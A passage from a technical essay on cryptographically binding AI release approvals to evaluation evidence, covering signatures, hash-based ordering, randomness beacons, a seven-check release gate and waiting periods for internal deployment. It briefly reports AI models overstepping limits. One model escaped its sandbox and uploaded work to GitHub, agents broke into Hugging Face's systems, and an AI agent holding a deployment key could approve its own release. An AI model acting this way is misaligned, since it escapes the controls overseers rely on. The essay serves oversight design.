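Each approver needs a personal key that is generated on a hardware token, never leaves it, and works only with a PIN. Before the key is first used, Corvane enters the matching public key in the log with the holder's name and role. Otherwise, someone could create a key in the name of an executive who has already left and sign with it. The token signs whatever hash the laptop sends, so malware could display one record and submit the hash of another. To catch this, approvers should look up the logged record on a different machine the same day.

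The number of signatures depends first on who has the authority to approve a release. At OpenAI, no number of signatures from the advisory group could replace that of the chief executive or a designee. But requiring only one signature makes the release depend on one token and on one person who may be under pressure to launch. Corvane therefore requires three signatures. The head of safety reports to the chief executive, who could pressure her, so the board member serves as the independent signer.

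Accepting any two signatures from a larger group is more convenient than requiring two particular ones, but noticeably less secure. Suppose each key has a 2% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others. If an approval needs two particular keys, the chance that both are stolen in a year is 0.04%. If any two of five will do, there are ten possible pairs and the chance is about 0.4%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. For example, if one IT administrator can reset everyone's token, requiring three signatures is little safer than requiring one.

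Corvane should also collect separate signatures rather than use a threshold scheme, in which several holders jointly compute one signature. Threshold signatures generally don't reveal who took part, and recording who took part is one of the main reasons to sign the approval.

Executives who let assistants manage their calendars and inboxes could easily hand over the signing token too. If an assistant signs every record on arrival, nobody can distinguish those approvals from ones the executive signed after a day of reading. The proof of order below would still hold, but the executive might not have known there was anything to approve. Giving the key to an automatic process is worse, because it can sign every release within a second of the bundle closing, without anyone making a decision. An AI agent that runs deployments and has access to the key could approve a deployment itself.

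When the chief executive is away, a deputy should sign with the deputy's own key. The log should already contain a statement, signed by the chief executive, that permits this until a stated date. In Racioppi's similar design, a delegate can receive only equal or narrower powers, and the checking software verifies every signature in the chain. Software can also have keys for signing facts it can check, such as that all eight hashes match. The log should label those keys as belonging to software, and the release rules shouldn't count their signatures as approvals.

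### Why the evidence must have come first

The central claim is that if a signed approval contains the hash of the evidence, the evidence already existed when the approver signed. The bundle has eight files and a tree of hashes, but the argument is the same as for a single file. Here E is the evidence, r is its hash and A is the approval record that contains r.

1. The signature checks against A under the approver's public key. Whoever made it therefore had the secret key and the whole of A, including r. The approver couldn't have left a blank for r and filled it in later, because the completed record would have a different hash and the signature would fail.

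2. So r existed when the approver signed. It remains to show that E did too.

3. If somebody obtained r by hashing E, then E existed before the signature and the claim holds.

4. Otherwise, somebody chose r first and made E fit it once the results were in. Anyone who could do that for whatever results arrived could do it twice, once for good results and once for bad ones, and would then have two different files with the same hash. With SHA-256, finding such a pair is infeasible.

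Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) conclude in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that "a hash value must follow its associated document in time."

The exception is that somebody might have guessed E before the tests were over, since E "existed" means only that somebody had that exact string of bytes. The strength of the claim therefore depends on how hard E is to guess.

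The argument assumes collision resistance, which step 4 relies on, and that signatures are unforgeable in the standard sense, meaning that an attacker who can obtain signatures on any documents he chooses still can't produce a valid signature on a new one. Unforgeability protects the approver against outsiders who want to fake her approval. It offers less protection when the approver is the suspect, since she has the key. She might try to make the signature first and find a record for it afterwards. With the toy RSA key from earlier, she could pick the signature 16, which checks against the hash 4, and look for any record with that hash. With a real key, she would have to find a record with a prescribed 256-bit hash, which takes about 2^256 attempts. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a dishonest signer can craft a key for which one signature fits two documents, but she needs both documents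 when she makes the key, so registering keys in advance blocks this.

### The formal definitions

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, states properties of this kind as games that an attacker tries to win. In Kao's system, software describes each event, such as a model run, by a fixed number k of hashes and signs them together. The attacker breaks *evidence binding* by producing two different events and one signed item that checks correctly against both. Kao proves that

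chance of breaking evidence binding ≤ k × chance of finding a hash collision

If the same k hashes match two different events, at least one of those hashes must match two different inputs. With k = 12, near the top of the range Kao considers typical, the attacker's chance is at most twelve times that of someone looking for a collision directly. This bound doesn't depend on the signature scheme, so it holds even if the attacker is the approver and has the key. For Corvane, one signed approval therefore can't fit two different evidence bundles.

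*Non-equivocation* concerns the log. The attacker wins by producing two different sequences of entries whose chains end in the same hash. Kao shows that the chance of this is at most n times the chance of a collision, where n is the length of the longer chain. Corvane's approval cites the hash of entry 618, so it also fixes all the entries up to 618.

Kao's proof has a gap when the two chains differ in length. Tracing both back from the shared final hash may lead to the start of the shorter chain, which Kao sets to all zeros, without turning up a collision. In that case, the forger would have found an entry in the longer chain that hashes to all zeros. Nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256, but assuming it can't be done is separate from assuming that collisions can't be found. Corvane avoids the extra assumption by numbering the entries. Two final entries with different numbers are different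 inputs, so if they have the same hash, they are a collision. The definition also doesn't cover a company that keeps two logs with two final hashes and shows one to its board and the other to a regulator. The board and the regulator would have to compare hashes to notice.

Kao's definitions don't include time, since the attacker may produce both events whenever he likes. Getting from binding to order requires the extra argument in step 4 and evidence nobody could have guessed.

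### Signing before the results are in

Suppose Corvane's bundle contained only five files, each with the word "pass" or "fail". There would be 2^5 = 32 possible bundles, so an approver could compute all 32 roots on Monday and sign an approval for each. When the tests ended on Friday, a colleague could publish the approval that matched and delete the other 31. Every signature and hash would verify, even though the approver had not seen the results.

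Replacing the verdicts with scores helps less than one would expect. A test with 200 questions has 201 possible scores, so five such tests allow 201^5 combinations, or about 3.3 × 10^11. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can hash them all in under six minutes. If each processor core makes 10,000 signatures a second, signing them all would take one core about a year and a thousand cores about nine hours. A hardware token that makes ten signatures a second would need a thousand years, which is another reason to keep keys in tokens. But the approver doesn't need to sign every combination if earlier versions of the model let her predict each score to within ten questions either way. That leaves 21^5 combinations, about four million, which the token can sign in under five days.

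Full transcripts are too hard to guess for this to work. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) quotes an estimate that English text holds roughly one bit of information per character, so a 1,000-character answer has something like 2^1000 plausible wordings. A model's answers may be far more predictable to someone who can run the model with the same settings, but running it on the test questions is doing the test, so the evidence would still exist before the signature. The salts that Corvane mixes into each file also make the files hard to guess for outsiders and for an approver working alone.

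### Making several files share one hash

With a weak hash function, the approver wouldn't need 32 signatures, because one would fit every outcome. In November 2007, a year before the US presidential election, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a hash and announced that it belonged to a file naming the winner (*Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, 2007). They had prepared twelve PDF files, including ones for Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, that all had the same hash under MD5, a function then in wide use. They explained the method on the same page. Each PDF held a hidden image with room for random-looking bytes, and they used that space for eleven collisions that made the twelve hashes match. Computing a collision took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary computer. The team had started with eight candidates and later added four more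 without redoing any work. They also published a digital signature that was valid for all twelve files.

An approver could do this with twelve versions of a test report. With SHA-256, each collision would take about 2^128 attempts, so even the 31 collisions needed to cover every pass/fail result would take about 2^133. The danger is that somebody picks a weaker function on purpose. Haber and Stornetta noticed in 1991 that a signer normally wants the scheme to be sound, while someone who asks for a timestamp may benefit from a hash function with easy collisions. The company that wants to launch is in the same position as the person asking for a timestamp, so outsiders should accept only hash functions on a published list.

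*Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) had described a more general attack the year before, and the election trick built on it. In the general attack, the attacker doesn't need to list the possible results in advance. SHA-256 reads a file in 64-byte blocks and updates a 256-bit internal state after each one. The attacker starts from 2^k different states and searches for blocks that make them merge in pairs, then repeats this with the resulting states until one is left. She computes the final hash from that state and signs it. When the real results arrive, she writes them down and tries one extra block after another until the state matches one of her 2^k starting states. She then appends the blocks she prepared to lead from that state to the signed hash.

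For a hash of n bits, building the tree takes about 2^((n+k)/2) attempts and finding the connecting block takes about 2^(n−k). With n = 256, the two are equal at k ≈ 85, where each takes about 2^171 attempts. Blackburn, Stinson and Upadhyay showed in *On the Complexity of the Herding Attack* (2010) that this was too low, because the states don't pair off as neatly as Kelsey and Kohno had assumed. Their corrected figure for SHA-256 is about 2^174 hash computations, or 2^182 steps once sorting and matching are included. Benedikt, Fischlin and Huppert report in *Nostradamus goes Quantum* that others have since found a way to build the tree without the extra factor, so 2^171 is again a fair estimate. At a billion billion attempts a second, 2^171 attempts would take about 10^26 years.

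Benedikt and colleagues also worked out how many steps the attack would take on a quantum computer. For a 256-bit hash, the figure is about 2^110, ignoring small factors. Finding a plain collision would take about 2^85 steps with the quantum method they cite, so a company that expects such machines within the lifetime of its records could use SHA-512. On ordinary computers too, an approver who can list the likely results would need less work to find a plain collision, which takes 2^128 steps rather than 2^171.

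Even a successful attack would leave about 5,500 bytes of gibberish (86 blocks of 64 bytes) at the end of the forged file. Haber and Stornetta suggested fixing the format of documents to expose such forgeries, since few random strings make valid text. The hidden images in the election PDFs show that the format has to be strict. Corvane should reject files with unexplained attachments and be warier of PDFs than of plain text.

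### When the evaluator and the approver collude

The salts fail if the evaluator helps the approver. Corvane's lead evaluator could choose all the salts on Monday and give them to the chief executive. For a bundle of pass/fail verdicts, the chief executive would again have only 32 candidates and could sign them all before any test ran. Any secret random value that one of the two picks has the same weakness, because they can share it with each other.

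Including a value that neither of them can know in advance fixes this. A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. NIST, the US standards agency, runs one. According to its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the beacon publishes a "pulse" every minute containing 512 fresh random bits, the time, a signature and a hash linking it to earlier pulses. After scoring the last answer, Corvane's evaluators send a hash of all transcripts and scores to the log. They then wait for a later pulse, copy it into the run register as its final line, and close the bundle. The root now depends on a number that didn't exist while the tests were running. Even if the evaluator and the chief executive cooperate, they can't compute the root, or sign an approval containing it, before the pulse appears.

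If the evaluators could use any pulse, they could take one from before the tests and prepare 32 approvals after it. The earlier log entry prevents this because it lets outsiders see that the pulse came after the scores. The conspirators could still log one guess and hope it was right, or invent the results altogether, which no beacon can detect.

The beacon adds another party to trust. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, point out that a dishonest operator could calculate pulses ahead of time, and their design limits this by feeding in unpredictable values from outside. NIST still labels its service a beta prototype. Corvane should therefore copy pulses from two beacons side by side, such as NIST's and the University of Colorado's, so that anyone who wanted the values early would need leaks from both. Kelsey and colleagues also describe a more elaborate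 way of combining beacons, in which each operator commits to its random number a pulse ahead. Corvane doesn't need this to date a file, but an auditor who uses the numbers to pick transcripts does, because otherwise the last operator to publish could influence the choice.

A regulator could also supply a fresh random number of its own. In an experiment reported in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a security chip signed the hash of an agent's result together with a number from an outside checker. The checker can then tell that the chip signed after the number was issued, but anyone else has to trust that the checker didn't hand over the number early.

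### Putting dates around each step

The hash link shows that the evidence came before the approval. If the release entry in the log contains the hash of the approval, that hash shows that the approval came before the release entry. Neither hash shows the date of any of these events. For dates, Corvane needs a timestamp and a beacon pulse. The timestamp sets the latest time at which the file could have been completed, as printing its hash in a newspaper would. The beacon pulse sets the earliest time, just as a newspaper in a hostage photograph shows that the photograph was taken after the paper was printed.

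People have done the latter for decades. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) recounts that the company Surety has run a chain of hashes since 1995 and prints the current one in the New York Times. Surety uses the method that Haber and Stornetta published in 1991, from which approval logs of the kind Corvane uses also descend. They wanted a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered and sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. In their scheme, a service receives hashes from many clients and issues numbered certificates:

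certificate n = (n, time, client, hash of the document, link)

The link in certificate n contains the time, client and document hash from certificate n−1, plus a hash of that certificate's own link. The service signs the whole certificate. It can't postdate a document, because the certificate would have to contain information from requests that haven't arrived yet. It can't backdate one, because other clients already hold the certificates issued just after the false date, and those don't mention the document. The service could then cheat only by inventing a chain of false certificates long enough to tire out whoever is checking.

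The link to the previous log entry in Corvane's approval record works in the same way. If many companies write to the log, the latest entry is as unpredictable as a beacon pulse, and an approval signed early and held back would cite a suspiciously old entry. If only Corvane writes to the log, a few times a month, the link adds little, because Corvane decides what the entries contain. Haber and Stornetta described the same limit. A link places a document only between its neighbours, so the scheme suits busy logs.

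To guard against a dishonest timestamp service, Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's own hash to select witnesses from a large pool. If a tenth of the pool would lie and the hash selects twenty witnesses, a cheat would have to try about 10^20 versions of the document to get twenty liars.

With dates added, Corvane's release looks like this:

```
Mon  9 Nov  17:30   last answer scored; hash of transcripts
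                    and scores logged (entry 617)

Tue 10 Nov  14:00   beacon pulse ......... evidence not complete before this
            14:12   evaluators close the bundle and compute the root
            14:21   timestamp (entry 618). evidence complete by now
              |
              |     at least 19 hours 39 minutes
              |
Wed 11 Nov  10:00   beacon pulse ......... approval not signed before this
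            10:40   first of three approvers signs
            11:05   third approver signs
            11:12   timestamp (entry 619). approval signed by now

Thu 12 Nov  09:00   release gate checks the approval; model goes
                    live (entry 620)
```

The root already contains a pulse from Tuesday, but the approvers copy a second one, from Wednesday, into the record to prove that they signed after it was published. Without it, the timestamps would show only that they signed between Tuesday at 14:12 and Wednesday at 11:12, which could mean a minute after the bundle closed. Anyone can calculate from the Tuesday timestamp and the Wednesday pulse that the finished evidence existed for at least 19 hours and 39 minutes before anyone signed. This doesn't show whether the approvers had the files all that time or opened them.

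Corvane should timestamp each approval immediately instead of in a weekly batch. Racioppi concedes that an operator can suppress entries without detection until the next outside timestamp, and proposes shorter intervals or a co-signing party. Corvane should also timestamp refusals and withdrawn drafts. Haber and Stornetta argued for routinely stamping everything, because a company usually doesn't know at the time which documents will become embarrassing, and by the time it does, it can no longer alter them.

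### Keeping old signatures valid

Approvals may matter for many years, and signature schemes can fail sooner. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on December 2 that AI companies had told US agencies of discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, although the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid but wouldn't say which algorithms it affects, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, so a company can't tell whether its own signature scheme is among them. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that Anthropic has also published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-DSA, a newer signature standard meant to resist quantum computers, though the attack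 poses no immediate threat. Signing every approval under both an old and a new scheme takes little extra work, and a forger would have to break both.

Bayer and colleagues showed in 1992 how to preserve existing signatures. Corvane timestamps the record and its signature together. If someone breaks the signature scheme five years later, the timestamp shows that the signature dates from a time when only the key's holder could have made it. Corvane can renew an ageing timestamp in the same way, by having a newer service stamp the document and the old timestamp together. The 1991 paper had recommended stamping only the old timestamp. That fails if the hash function is weak, because a forger could then find a second document that matches the old timestamp.

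### What the signature can't show

These methods establish only when certain strings of bytes existed. The transcripts may still be false, and the decision to release may have come long before the signature. For example, the chief executive may have promised investors the launch date in September and signed in November because the gate required it.

A valid signature shows that somebody used key 3 with its PIN, and Corvane's register shows whose key that is, but neither proves who signed. The chief executive could have lent the token to an assistant or left it in a laptop overnight, and could later claim either to escape blame. Corvane can reduce this doubt by requiring approvers to sign in front of a witness, such as the company secretary, who checks who is holding the token and adds her own signature.

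## Releasing only the model that was approved

A correctly signed approval has no effect if Corvane's servers run a different model, or if the software that deploys models doesn't check for an approval. Either failure can happen without dishonesty. According to *Kargo Enterprise 1.12*, a September 2026 announcement from Akuity, which sells release software, sign-off records are often kept outside the deployment pipeline. In that case, an engineer could deploy a model while its approval was still a draft in another system.

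### What outsiders can learn about the served model

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can connect a developer's published safety tests to the model that answers their requests. A silent update is a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and that the provider doesn't disclose. The change might be new weights, a rewritten system prompt, a looser safety filter, or a rule that sends some requests to a different model.

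The August 2026 study covered nine companies that offer their own models through a programming interface: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covered seven hosting services: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Using public documents and ordinary customer access, one rater answered 29 questions about each of the nine providers and four other questions about each host. The rater recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, some from archived pages up to a year old. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. Where every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples, which makes those zeros more reliable than the overall ranking.

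The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The answers about safety tests matter more here than the total scores.

| Practice | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a fixed version that customers can request | 5 |
| Name the exact version they tested | 1 |
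| Let an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

Anthropic was the only provider that named the tested version, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it partial credit. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but the figure may not describe the model that customers use. Even an exact name doesn't prove which model produced a response, because the provider's own server writes the model name in each response.

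Even extensive documentation can fail to link evaluation results to a specific model version, as happened with GPT-5. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. Customers can request a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI didn't specify which dated version produced the scores. An auditor who wanted to repeat a test would have to guess which version to use, and might also breach OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI is one of six providers, out of the nine, whose terms prohibit or could discourage independent benchmarking.

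A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Identical weights can behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own interface doesn't. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed 4-bit format. Groq serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the format.

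Replicate does better because it identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that a provider can tie test results to a fixed version with existing technology. That seems right, and a developer with secret weights could also publish a hash, because nobody can work out the weights from it. But a customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it displays, so their claim that the evaluator can verify that the served files are bit-for-bit identical to the tested ones is too strong.

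The study measured only public information, so a company with a strict internal release gate that it hadn't described publicly would score zero on the last row of the table. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and don't treat a low score as evidence of misconduct. Their results therefore don't show how often companies serve a model they haven't tested. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, complained of the same gap and compared AI models with operating systems, where reproducible builds let outsiders compare the hash of each component. Outsiders could check an AI model's hash in the same way, but few could afford to rebuild a large model by training it again.

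### Computing the model digest

Corvane's approval record contains a model digest covering the weights, system prompt and filters. A large model's weights usually fill hundreds of files, so Corvane first reduces them to a Merkle root, W. It then hashes the system prompt to get P and the filter software with its settings to get F, and combines the three:

model digest = H("model", W, P, F)

The digest should also cover the model's tools and any limit on how long it may reason, because web access or more time can make the same weights more capable. Corvane left these out of its November record and should add them to the next one.

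Hashing the weights is quick enough to do at every launch. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. A processor core that hashes two gigabytes a second would take about eight minutes, and fifty cores working on different files would take ten seconds. Corvane therefore has no good reason to compare file names or version labels instead.

The gate has to hash the copy that the servers will load, at the numerical precision they will use. If Corvane tests 16-bit weights and then compresses them to 8 bits, the digests won't match and the gate will block the launch. The gate should block it, because compression can change a model's answers, as it did for the small Llama model tested in an enclave. Corvane hashes the system prompt as a template, with blanks for the date and the user's name, because otherwise the digest would change with every conversation.

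Developers can already sign models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a tool that builds and signs a manifest of a model's files. The tool can use Sigstore, a free signing service that ties each signature to an email account or an automated build system and records it in a public log. The signature lets a customer detect a tampered download and see who published the files. It doesn't show that anybody tested the files or approved their release, so Corvane still needs the separate approval record.

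### The release gate's checks in order

On Thursday morning an engineer asks the release gate to launch the model. The gate runs seven checks and blocks the launch if any fails.

1. Signatures. The gate verifies each signature over the whole approval record, using the public keys registered in the log. It does this first because an attacker could have altered any field in a record whose signatures don't check.

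2. Required approvers. Keys 3, 7 and 11 must belong to the chief executive, the head of safety and the chair of the board's safety committee. Valid signatures from three engineers would fail, as would one from a key that Corvane had cancelled before the signing.

3. Evidence hash. The gate recomputes the Merkle root of the frozen bundle, compares it with 5d3ab8… in the record and confirms that the bundle has eight files. If the log contains a newer version of the bundle, the gate waits until the approvers have signed again.

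4. Model digest. The gate hashes the files on the serving machines and compares the result with 9c07e1… in the record. It also compares the weights with those named in each test file. Without this second comparison, the approvers could sign for a model that nobody had tested.

5. Expiry. The date must be before 12 May 2027 according to an outside time service, since an administrator could set the server's own clock back. The log must not contain an entry that withdraws the approval.

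6. Permitted use. The request must be for Corvane's own app or programming interface. A request to copy the weights to a partner's data centre would fail here even though every signature and hash was valid.

7. Log entry. The approval must appear in the log as entry 619, and the log's latest hash must match the copies held outside the company. The gate then adds a release entry containing the approval's hash, and only after that does the model receive requests.

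The gate should also block the launch when it can't finish a check, for example because the log is offline. Otherwise, anyone who could disconnect the log could release a model. The gate also logs refusals, so that a reader can see if an engineer made several failed requests before one passed.

Someone could still replace the files after the gate checks them at 09:00 and before the servers load them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* describes a similar gap for facts that may change after someone attests to them, such as whether a doctor's licence is valid, and uses expiry times to keep it short. Corvane can close the gap completely for files by having each server request the weights by hash from read-only storage and hash them again while loading.

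### Borrowing from software release practice

Software companies have long had parts of such a gate. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists each step in building a program, who may perform it, and which of its output files the next step must use as input. Verification software compares the files' hashes between steps, so it detects any file swapped between testing and packaging.

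SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used set of standards for secure software builds, defines a signed verification summary. A trusted checker examines all the evidence once, then signs a short statement with the program's hash, the policy it applied, the time and the result. Corvane could use the same format so that a thousand servers don't each have to repeat all seven checks. The gate would perform them once and sign a summary, and each server would check that summary against the files it loads. However, anyone who stole the gate's signing key could send those servers an unapproved model.

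Code review has the closest equivalent to an approval that lapses when the product changes. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, a project's owners can turn on a setting that cancels existing approvals whenever the programmer adds a new change. Without it, a programmer could win approval for a harmless edit and then add a harmful one before merging both.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate for AI systems assembled from other people's models, datasets and software packages. Suppliers sign claims about how they built an item and tie them to its hash. The gate verifies the claims, scans the files, and allows, quarantines or blocks the item. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when opened, and the gate quarantines it. The gate is designed more to stop malicious downloads than to control a company's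 own launches, and the test results it uses are mainly a summary of minimal checks. This is a position paper, and they haven't yet reported results, but they plan to try the gate on reproduced attacks and measure its delays and false alarms.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes a design for the deployment step in which an AI agent never holds the credentials to deploy software. A separate hub checks the agent's signed statements, confirms that none is missing and applies a fixed rule. In the paper's example, the rule requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, approval from two reviewers and no serious known vulnerabilities. The author built a working prototype and illustrated the design with software deployment and medical prescribing, but reported no measurements of its speed or resistance to attack.

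Corvane can copy the practice of separating the requester from the holder of the credentials. The fixed rule is harder to adapt, because software can count vulnerabilities, but people have to judge whether two working jailbreaks are acceptable given the filter. Corvane's gate therefore checks only that authorized people made that judgment about this model and this evidence.

### Changes that cancel an approval

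AI companies often alter deployed systems, so Corvane needs rules for changes made after signing. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. The provider would also have to log and disclose a change to a component, such as a prompt, filter or tool. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and warn that a provider could tune a model to the fixed prompts while its behaviour drifted on other prompts.

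A release gate can enforce the component trigger automatically by comparing hashes. Deciding whether behaviour has shifted requires new tests and someone to judge the results. Under Corvane's rule, an approval covers a changed component only if the record permits the change in advance. The kind of change determines which tests the evaluators repeat.

| Change | What Corvane needs before serving it |
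|---|---|
| Weights, including brief fine-tuning | All five evaluations and new signatures |
| Numerical precision | A sample of every evaluation, or all of them if scores move by more than chance would explain; new signatures |
| System prompt | Sabotage and jailbreak tests and new signatures |
| Filter replaced or loosened | Jailbreak tests and new signatures |
| Filter tightened, where the approval permits it | A log entry |
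| New tool or longer reasoning time | Cyberattack, AI research and sabotage tests and new signatures |
| Same files on more servers | Nothing, since the digest is unchanged |

The rule for weights is strict because even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Staff can tighten a filter without new signatures, which lets them respond to an attack at night. They can do this because the digest covers the loosest permitted filter setting, and the gate accepts anything stricter.

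Suppose Corvane's biology filter scores each request from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles weapons work and blocks anything above 0.30. The two jailbreaks found by the outside laboratory score 0.72 and 0.45, so the filter blocks both. Eight days after launch, biology teachers complain that the filter rejects 2% of their ordinary questions. An engineer raises the limit to 0.60, which would cut wrongful rejections to 0.4%.

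| Component | Approved on 11 November | Edited on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (W) | b41f70… | b41f70… |
| System prompt (P) | 07ce92… | 07ce92… |
| Filters (F) | d8a315… | 6e20bb… |
| Model digest | 9c07e1… | f35d48… |

Because the digest covers the filter as well as the weights, the gate finds no approval for f35d48… and rejects this edit. The model stays online with the old filter while the teachers wait. If the digest covered only the weights, the edit would pass every check and the second jailbreak would get through, even though the approvers justified the release by saying the filter stops both.

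The evaluators next try a limit of 0.40, which still blocks both known jailbreaks and reduces wrongful rejections to 1.1%. They keep the biology results, because those came from the same weights with no filter, but ask the laboratory to repeat the jailbreak test, because the looser filter might admit an attack that nobody had bothered to refine when the limit was 0.30. A week later the new results are in version 2 of the bundle, the three approvers sign a new record, and the gate accepts the change. The new record also withdraws the old approval. The old filter was stricter here, but when an update fixes a dangerous flaw, a leftover approval would let someone put the flawed version back into service.

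Engineers usually keep a setting like this limit in a control panel, where they can change it in seconds without deploying anything. A gate that ran only at launch would miss such a change, so Corvane's servers send every settings change through the gate and recompute P and F every few minutes. They need to hash the much larger weights only when loading them.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Corvane also has to stop a running model when its approval expires or is withdrawn. Each server holds a 24-hour permit, which the gate renews only if the approval is still in force. If the head of safety withdraws her approval at noon, the last server stops by noon the next day. One-hour permits would stop servers sooner, but a gate failure longer than an hour would take the whole product offline. A reasonable compromise is to use 24-hour permits along with a stop command that any approver can issue.

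The same mechanism enforces the 60-day condition on the repeat jailbreak test, because the gate stops renewing permits in January if the result is missing. Corvane should warn customers well before then, because the prospect of a sudden shutdown would put heavy pressure on the approvers to extend the deadline.

Companies sometimes find reasons to withdraw access to a model. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model, then in internal use, that spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then uploaded its work to GitHub. Tests before deployment had missed this kind of failure. OpenAI paused access and later restored it in a limited form. With evidence-bound approvals, the log would contain a withdrawal followed by a new approval, tied to the new tests and with a narrower permitted use.

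### Use inside the company

Corvane's approval of 11 November covers its public launch, but staff might have been using the model since September to write code and run experiments, with access to the company's own systems. METR, which evaluates AI systems, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can carry unacceptable risks, both from people who misuse a model and from a model that acts against its developer's intentions. It added that even storing a powerful model's weights is dangerous if thieves could take them. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release without also delaying development and internal use.

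OpenAI introduced an internal gate for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume. In mid-August, many workloads involving Astra were still paused because they didn't meet the new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a large training run restarted on 28 August, after its requirements were in place.

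Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its authorised limits, and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls these evaluations "blocking". Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) likewise describes "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment".

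The pauses considerably set back OpenAI's research, which suggests that the company enforced its rules. But the system card's account of internal deployment doesn't include the pass mark, the length of the restricted period or who could lift the block. The signatures on an evidence-bound approval for internal use would record who could lift the block. To show that the pass mark was set in advance, OpenAI would need to log a hash of the rules before testing began, since a hash logged afterwards would be equally valid for rules written to suit the scores.

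*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes using hashes to enforce a waiting period. It was posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. Under the proposal, a developer would file the hash of each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at some point in training) with an auditor, and could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems such as those involving long tasks or groups of agents take longer to find.

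The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. Developers could continue training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking that too, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

The filed hash prevents a developer from waiting out the period with one model and then using another. Even one more training step changes the hash, so under a strict rule the improved checkpoint needs its own wait. annawang lists a looser option, in which the wait for one checkpoint could also cover others that are similar enough. Someone would then have to judge similarity by other means, since the hashes can't show it.

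Filing takes so little effort that a developer could file a checkpoint every day, test hardly any of them, and later use whichever one performed best. The auditor could confirm that the waiting period had passed, but not that anyone had used it for testing. Combining the wait with an evidence-bound approval would solve this, because the internal gate would require both a filing date at least 10 days old and a signed approval citing finished tests of that exact checkpoint. The auditor would also need a way to detect checkpoints that the developer used without filing them.

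Ten days seems short, since it includes only six to eight working days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release and spent three of them actively testing it. A starting period of 28 days would fit these precedents better.

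In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), supports a waiting period for a different reason. He wants to limit how fast AI systems can speed up the development of their successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report that he proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In the forecasting model they used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even if the delay is that small, evaluators would still gain time for testing.

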